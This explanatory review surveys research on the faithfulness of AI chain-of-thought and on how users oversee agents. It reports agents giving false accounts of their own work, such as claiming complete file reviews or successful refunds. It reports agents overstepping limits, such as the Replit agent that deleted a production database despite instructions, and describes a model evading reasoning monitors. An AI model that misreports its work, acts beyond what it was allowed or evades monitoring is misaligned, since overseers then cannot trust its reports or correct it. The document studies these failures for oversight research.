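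The method dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these biases affected the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step text did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two newer models that write reasoning text. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

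Young repeated the test in 2026 with 498 multiple-choice questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was that the user favoured an answer, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young searched for set phrases, then used a panel of three LLMs. In related work, he applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could change the order of those in the middle.

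The type of hint can matter even more. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning texts acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so someone reading them would rarely learn that a helpful hint had influenced the model.

Users who see only the final answer learn less. When Young searched for keywords, he found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The 87.5% figure may also be too high, because a keyword search can count texts that mention a hint without acknowledging that the model followed it.

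A calculation shows how much a reader can conclude when a text doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints influence 20% of a model's answers (an invented figure), and the model never claims to have followed a hint that had no effect. If *a* is the share of influenced answers for which the text acknowledges the hint, the chance that a hint influenced the answer despite the text's silence is

0.2 × (1 − a) / [0.2 × (1 − a) + 0.8]

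| What the reader sees | Share acknowledged (a) | Chance of influence if the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20% |
| Answer only | 28.6% | 15% |
| Reasoning text, least faithful model | 39.7% | 13% |
| Reasoning text, most faithful model | 89.9% | 2% |

When the most faithful model doesn't mention a hint, the reader can be fairly confident that the hint had no effect, but the reader learns little from the same omission by the least faithful model. Nobody can tell the two models apart from a single explanation, because both may give the same sensible argument. Training models to report honestly could raise *a*, but readers would still need someone to measure it.

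Models might be more faithful in normal use than in tests with planted hints, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness was giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different justification each time. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether bridge A is older than bridge B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is older than A. Someone who saw only one of the answers might find its argument persuasive. In this study, models trained to write reasoning text were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

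Many researchers nonetheless treat a model's step-by-step text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such text also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### The case for reading it anyway

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, argues that critics have drawn too strong a conclusion from these results. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it agrees that nobody should take everything in a reasoning text at face value, but it considers complete faithfulness a very high bar that most safety work may not need to meet. METR suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need planning or a good memory, rather than as the model's account of itself.

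This view makes most sense for difficult tasks. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its answer doesn't depend on whether its explanation is true. On a long task, a model may have to write down intermediate results and reread them. If it can't succeed without those notes, they must contain some of the information it uses. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's work and another 2025 study, which both found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

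Most hint experiments don't test whether a model can leave out reasoning it needs to write down, because it can copy a suggested answer without writing out any steps. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning text might still be unable to leave out a complicated plan.

The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that Turpin and colleagues' experiment shows the question can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. But the reasoning could still have a large effect on the answer.

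METR's argument is convincing for information that a model needs, but that is only part of what users want to know. An agent that tidies up a large folder may have to write down which files it will delete, but not why it chose to delete them instead of moving them. So its reasoning text is probably a better guide to its plan than to its motives. Users also can't easily tell which tasks are hard enough for a model to need its notes.

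### What automated monitors can find

METR mainly asked whether developers can monitor a model, which is easier than explaining it. A monitor, often another LLM, searches reasoning texts for signs of trouble, such as evidence that a model copied an answer. It doesn't have to work out everything else that affected the result. According to a brief summary, PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, METR built a detector that identified with high accuracy when a model had used clues, even when the reasoning text was unfaithful.

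Du and colleagues tested how well LLMs can find the important steps in a reasoning text. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance that the model would end with the answer it originally gave:

importance = chance after the step − chance before the step

They estimated these chances by having the model finish its solution 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps looked similar because the model wondered in both whether it had made a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

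This measure improves on Levy and colleagues' test by following the final answer, so a change of wording alone doesn't count. But it has a similar weakness, because a step that the model was certain to take anyway scores zero, even if the solution depends on it.

LLMs that judged the steps from the text alone found few of the important ones. The best scored about one-ninth of the researchers' estimate of the highest score possible with such noisy measurements. Training on labeled examples helped, but the trained models still reached only about half of that maximum when a solution ended in a wrong answer, and 10–20% when it ended in a right one. They may have done better on solutions with wrong answers partly because the important step was often the last one, which stated the answer.

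So the text contains some information that an untrained LLM doesn't pick up, and people may miss it too. Levy and colleagues' participants did not improve significantly over the 50 questions. The trained models were given examples with the correct answers. Participants might have improved if someone had shown them the answers too, but neither study reports trying this.

Du and colleagues also studied hints, using a small model that judged whether people had behaved badly in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of the model's reasoning texts contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. With a hint that the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. A reader would see a moral argument in both cases, but with the hint, the verdict was usually determined before the argument began.

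Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These results came mostly from such deliberate tests, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

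OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit METR's argument about difficult tasks. But OpenAI concluded that developers also need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers had already called monitoring a model's reasoning text valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

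## Do users come to believe false things about what an agent has done?

One participant in a 2026 study believed that an agent had put three items in an online shopping cart when it had put in only two. The participant had asked for a Hawaiian pizza and later added garlic puffs and fries to the order. They had read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three additions.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran the study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. So users sometimes believe false things about what an agent has done. Recent agents also give many false reports of their own work, but the studies so far don't show how often users believe them in ordinary use.

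The 12 participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with AI agents, though not with Magentic-UI. They could follow the agent through its trace, a record that lists the plan and each action, with summaries and screenshots. They could also edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The researchers gave them three tasks to run at the same time, to encourage multitasking. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, these are the results:

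| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, and not all of them involved a false belief. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The other three presumably thought the total was based on real prices. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

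Other participants noticed a problem but accepted it anyway. One received five of the six tuna recipes and called the list "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". The cart is the clearest example of a false belief, although it is only one case. The log was wrong about what the agent had done, and the participant believed the log rather than the cart itself.

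Participants found the trace long and repetitive, which made it hard to review after they had been doing something else. Ordinary users don't know in advance that there is a mistake to find, but even people who know that a run has failed need time to find out why. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) gave six daily users of LLMs the screen recordings of three failed web tasks each, and they took about 15 minutes to find the faults in all three. The mistakes that people struggle to pinpoint can be tiny, such as pressing the plus sign beside "children" to add an adult.

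### How a reasonable process came to justify a wrong result

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried to make the trace easier to review. They designed three kinds of summary:

- Flowchart: the agent's main actions, joined by arrows.
- Citation: a short text that justifies the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- Specification: a checklist of what a correct answer requires, and a list of the assumptions the agent made.

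Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They always had access to the full trace. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the trace and did not correct its errors, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met also appeared as met in the checklist. The experiment therefore tested how people judge a clear summary of an agent's own account, including any errors in it.

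Each kind of summary came with two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

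Participants were worst at judging wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which puts the most emphasis on the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Others pointed to the evidence on the screen, including one who accepted a wrong answer because the display offered "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

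The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. A sensible plan would be to open the aquarium's website, find the prices of tickets and passes, multiply the ticket prices by four visits, and compare the totals. The agent can follow all of those steps and still guess the youth price. A flowchart of that run would look much the same as if the agent had read the price from the page, because the plan is sound either way and the mistake is in how the agent carried out one step.

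A reasonable process is only evidence for an answer if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of those with wrong ones (invented figures). The chance that an answer is right, given that its process looks reasonable, is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

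The reader learns almost nothing from this check, since the chance was 50% before they looked. It may become even less useful as agents get better at planning, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the details.

Looking at the process is still useful for finding missing steps. One participant rejected a wrong answer because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, a check the task required. Participants also felt lost when a summary showed too little of the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations.

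The ranking of the three summaries is uncertain. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The gap of 26 percentage points between the flowchart and the specification is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 54 points if we treat the judgements as independent. Participants' explanations are better evidence that a reasonable process can mislead people, because they show this happening to several people on several tasks.

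### A clearer display made people surer of wrong answers

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants, again from a large technology company, each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

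The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
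| Confidence when participants missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the original one. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the new interface (77%, compared with 73%), but the paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that participants rejected with the original interface.

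The change in confidence is more troubling. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7:

| Participant's judgement | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original interface, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt can prompt someone to check again before they act. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases.

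The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. As in the second study, the ticks were based on the trace, so a false claim in the trace could get one. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Confirming several details may make people feel that they have checked the whole answer.

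Samples this small can show that a problem exists, but they give only a rough idea of its size. Participants caught 13 of 24 errors (54%), with a 95% interval from about 35% to 72%. The interval for accuracy runs from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero, and the researchers looked at several such subsets, so this result needs repeating. Some participants also contributed more than one judgement to each average, so the true uncertainty is greater. A study would need roughly 375 judgements of wrong answers with each interface, instead of 24, to reliably detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 54% to 64%.

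The participants were all technology workers who had used agents before. They knew their job was to judge the answer, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. People with less time or less experience with agents might well miss more errors.

### What experienced users report

Users' own accounts cover a much wider range of agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts collected from eight Reddit communities and dated January 2025 to June 2026. An LLM classifier found 4,367 posts about an agent failing to do a task as its user expected. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types.

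One type is "execution misrepresentation", in which an agent misreports what it did. It accounted for 679 failures (10.3%) and was the fourth most common type. In one case, an agent reported that it had finished work on 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them had not changed. Agents also misdescribed the files or services on the user's system (213 failures), the tools they had (204), and what a source contained (52).

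These figures don't show how often agents misreport their work. Only 2.7% of the posts described any failure, but most of the others were not reports of successful tasks. In a test against human labels, 95% of the failures the classifier flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the failures present. More importantly, as with the earlier surveys about hallucinations, users can report only what they have noticed.

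Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant considered five of the 23 types of failure, with a short scenario for each. They said whether they had experienced that type of failure, then rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Participants said they had experienced the failure in 187 of 365 cases.

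Participants tended to rate the types of failure they considered more serious as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61 across the 23 types. Execution misrepresentation was among the types rated as both serious and hard to notice. This is worrying, but participants only rated how noticeable a failure was, and nobody tested whether they would notice it. Some may have rated a failure as serious because they imagined it going unnoticed. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so its position relative to the others is uncertain.

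On a five-point scale, participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than participants who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the survey would give the same result even if it didn't, because users who missed a false report would not say they had experienced one.

People also forget failures they noticed. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Neither the types of failure people recalled unaided nor the ranking of types on Reddit was related to the types people recognised.

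Users in the survey often proposed checking the agent's work by hand after failures involving misrepresentation. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, now reviews every change before saving it, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". People who have not noticed a false report from an agent have less reason to do this.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. According to Lemkin, the agent also fabricated reports and user data.

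The agent then told him that he could not get the data back. According to Fortune (2025), the agent claimed that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work in this case. In posts quoted in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

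Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Lemkin credits the rollback. Both accounts agree that recovery was possible, although the agent had said it was not. A user who took the agent's word could have given up and lost the data for good.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the agent was lying or covering up, as press reports often say it was. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback that covers "any database changes" but refers to the development environment, where programmers try out changes. The deleted database was in production, the version in real use, and Replit had not yet separated the two automatically. So the agent may have drawn a wrong conclusion about a confusing system. Either way, it stated as fact something it had apparently not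 tested.

The agent's later confession needs the same care. Tom's Hardware quotes it as writing that it had "panicked" and had destroyed the production data. These claims do not all have the same support:

| The agent's claim | Support in the reporting |
|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| A rollback could not restore the data | Lemkin recovered the data |
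| It "panicked" | None beyond the agent's own words |

A user who has just caught an agent in a false statement may be inclined to believe its apology. But an LLM can give "panicked" as its reason for acting simply because people often explain mistakes that way. A user who accepts that explanation might conclude that calmer instructions would prevent another deletion. Masad instead announced technical changes, including separate databases for development and production, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

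Apart from the deletion itself, most of what the public knows about this case comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The case shows that an agent can give a dangerously wrong report of what its user can still do, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### How often do agents report work they did not do?

Researchers knew about such reports before the Replit case. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce described an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. Newer studies measure the problem across many models by comparing an agent's final report with a record of its actions.

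In the most recent study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files would have fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents to hide anything. They tested 12 models, mostly with 20 runs on each of five tasks.

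The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents opened every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge then classified the reports from the other 774:

- 152 (20%) admitted that the review was incomplete.
- 213 (28%) left the gap out.
- 409 (53%) claimed a complete review.

From the user's side, the last figure looks even worse. A user sees a claim of a complete review and wants to know whether to believe it. Suppose that every agent that did open all the files also claimed to have done so. There would then be 366 true claims and 409 false ones:

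409 / (366 + 409) ≈ 53%

So at least half of the agents' claims to have done a complete review were false. The share was higher if some of the thorough agents made no such claim.

Models differed in how they misled their users. These are four of the 12:

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: left it out | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
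| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model in the study, but when it didn't, it usually still claimed a full review. A model that usually finishes its work may therefore still misreport the work it leaves unfinished. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often didn't mention that it had left files unopened. A careful reader would find fewer false statements in its reports, but many readers would still assume that it had read everything.

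Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the skipped files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The agents missed more defects because they skipped files, not because they made a false claim, but the claim removes the user's reason to look at the skipped files.

These rates come from five long review tasks, where an agent can save work by skipping files and the user sees little sign of it. They may not hold for other work. Agents might report more accurately on a short task with an obvious result.

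In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. After each conversation, the test software checked the database to see whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Agents failed in 1,288 of the airline and retail conversations, and in nearly half of those they ended by saying they had succeeded. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database had no record of one.

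Agents succeeded in most of the conversations, so their claims of success were true more often than those in the file reviews. Even if every successful agent claimed success, about 11% of such claims would have been false in the airline tasks and 12% in the retail tasks. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because Advani could not clearly classify about a fifth of the failures. Advani classified the closing messages by searching for set phrases, and the results matched a human check in 91.5% of 200 cases.

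By contrast, agents providing technical support for phones and other devices falsely announced success in only 3% of their failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the device and see its state. Advani suggests that this second source of information may discourage false claims. That is plausible, since an agent can hardly tell a customer that a connection works when the customer can see that it doesn't. But this was the only one of the three areas where the customer had such access, and the rate may have been low for other reasons.

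Developers also acknowledge the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents published with the models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic adds that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it assigns parts of a task to, without verifying them, so a user may receive a false report from an agent that didn't do the work itself. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the unwanted behaviours it found in coding work.

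Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Advani showed the reports to users. The closest substitute is a test in which Advani had five LLMs read the conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. None scored above an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. They were much more likely to judge a task complete when the closing message contained confident phrases, whether or not the agent had succeeded. People also trust confident-sounding answers more, so they may make the same mistake, though they might notice things the models missed.

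Users would also have less information than the participants in the Magentic-UI studies. Those participants knew they had to judge the answer and had the full trace on the screen, yet they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Someone who reads only the closing message cannot tell whether the agent reviewed every file or only half of them. To find out, they would have to open the agent's log or ask for proof that doesn't rely on the agent's own account, such as a receipt that software creates whenever the agent uses a tool.

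## What happens when users wrongly predict what an agent will do?

Users who wrongly predict an agent's behaviour may give it access it will misuse, or avoid giving it work it would do well. A false explanation can cause a wrong prediction, but so can a few early successes or a misleading product name. Researchers have tested most of the steps from a false explanation to harm, but in separate studies with different participants.

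An invented example shows the steps. An agent tidies a shared folder. One day it tries to delete a spreadsheet, but a colleague has the file open and the system refuses. The agent asks its user what to do. When the user asks why it stopped, it replies, "I always check with you before I delete anything." In fact, it asks only when the system blocks a deletion. The rest might go like this:

1. The user accepts the explanation.
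2. They infer a general rule, that the agent asks before deleting.
3. They predict that it will ask next time.
4. They let it delete files anywhere in the folder and stop watching it.
5. The agent deletes a file that nobody has open but somebody needs.

The first step has the best evidence. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues, LLM-written explanations made people more likely to believe wrong answers. The later steps are less certain, and a user can stop the sequence at any of them, for example by keeping a backup.

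### Do explanations help people predict a model's behaviour?

Researchers test the second and third steps by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. These questions are changed versions of the original, called counterfactuals, and predicting the model's answers is called simulating the model.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked out a version for explanations written by LLMs. People read a question, the model's answer and its explanation. For each related question, they decide which answer the explanation implies, or that it implies none. The researchers leave out the questions with no implied answer and calculate

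precision = correct predictions / all predictions

The same test would work for the folder agent:

| New situation | What the explanation implies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to delete a report that a colleague has open | It will ask | Asks |
| It wants to delete a budget that the user has open | It will ask | Asks |
| It wants to delete a contract that nobody has open | It will ask | Deletes it |
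| It wants to rename a photo | Nothing | Not counted |

Two of the three predictions are correct, so the precision is 67%. The result depends heavily on which situations the tester picks. If the tester picked only open files, the false explanation would score 100%.

Even an explanation with correct facts can lead users to predict an agent's answers wrongly. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

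On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, Chen and colleagues found that explanations had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. People who predicted GPT-4's answers from its explanations would therefore have been wrong about one time in six. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01). Different people's ratings correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings alone doesn't explain why plausibility and precision were nearly unrelated.

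Both models are old now. The test also had no baseline, and someone who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers without reading any explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a baseline. They gave 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then changed one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other LLMs predicted the new answer without the explanation and then with it. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

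gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11–37%. But depending on the model, about 6–15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new answer wrong.

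The researchers also swapped each explanation for one by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Predictions became slightly worse. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell by less for the other four families. So a model's own explanation does seem to contain some information about the model that another model's explanation lacks. Yet the other model's explanation still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, probably because any sensible argument about a patient helps to predict what another sensible model will conclude. Such an argument would help little with the folder agent, because its real rule is not the sensible one.

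People seem to benefit much less from explanations than LLMs do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions with and without its explanations. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. If we treat the roughly 700 predictions in each condition as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −3 to 7 percentage points.

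In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions for five of the seven types of follow-up question, made no difference for one and lowered it for another. These results don't support their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. The rise in people's confidence is much clearer, and it could do harm by itself, since a user who feels sure about an agent has less reason to test it.

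Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

An LLM judge in the same study agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree half the time. So the gains Mayne and colleagues measured with LLMs may not apply to human readers. The search-and-rescue study found a much larger benefit for people, but only when the explanations were based on rules that imitated the agent's policy.

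Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers, but an agent can do far more than two things. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader who knows a summary "should include the key event" can predict what the summary will mention but not its wording. A similarly rough prediction is enough for the user of the folder agent, as long as it covers whether the agent will ask.

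### Expecting one success to lead to another

People also predict what an AI system can do from what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. The change in belief is

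Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where *b* is the person's estimate that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, and *x′* is the question whose response they saw.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to change it. A language model could learn to predict how people's estimates changed.

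This way of generalising can make a better model worse in use. In an example from the paper, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees B solve a hard calculus problem may assume that it can do all of mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

Suppose that the user has 100 questions of each kind. They ask A only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. They ask B everything and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *k* points, the totals are

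A: 100

B: 200 − 100k

B is the better choice when *k* is below 1, and A is better when *k* is above 1. If each wrong answer loses 5 points, a user who relies on B ends up with a net loss of 300 points. A user who knew B's limits would get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, so the harm comes entirely from the false belief about what B can do.

Vafa and colleagues compared real LLMs and found that larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. They inferred this from a model of people's beliefs and didn't observe anyone choosing an LLM for real work. The LLMs they compared are also more than two years old, and newer ones may have fewer odd gaps in their abilities.

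Participants saw answers without explanations, so the study shows that people can overgeneralise without being told anything false. A false explanation could make this worse by giving people a reason to generalise, but the study didn't test that.

### When agents do more than users expected

Some agents tell users what to expect by showing a plan before they act. A study by He and colleagues (2025) examined people's trust in LLM agents that carried out everyday tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that study's finding that people easily misjudge how far to trust an agent when its plan seems plausible but contains subtle errors. Similarly, several people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

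Pochampally and colleagues themselves studied what happens when an agent goes further than its user wanted. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
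| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task. The researchers call this reaction *delegation regret*, meaning that the user thinks the agent did the work well enough but regrets that it acted without their approval.

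The agent was following instructions when it sent the email, because the scenario had told students to have it sent. One student acknowledged having asked for this but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail". The students had wrongly predicted that the agent would pause before the final step, and nothing in OpenClaw's interface clearly showed that it wouldn't. Eight students were similarly surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it.

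The email also received the lowest rating for success, so students may have been partly dissatisfied with the email itself. The researchers also asked for the most confusing or risky aspect, which invited complaints even from students who did not mind much.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people react most strongly to actions that other people can see and that nobody can undo. They compare the email with the assignment check, which had higher stakes but caused no such reaction. In the assignment check, the agent only recommended a file, which the student would still have had to submit. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways and that they can't tell from their study which difference matters.

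Users report the same kinds of surprise in ordinary use. Of the 6,623 failures Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 498 involved an agent doing work outside its task, and 276 involved one taking a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 81 involved an agent asking when it should have carried on. These numbers don't measure how often each problem occurs, since people have more reason to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

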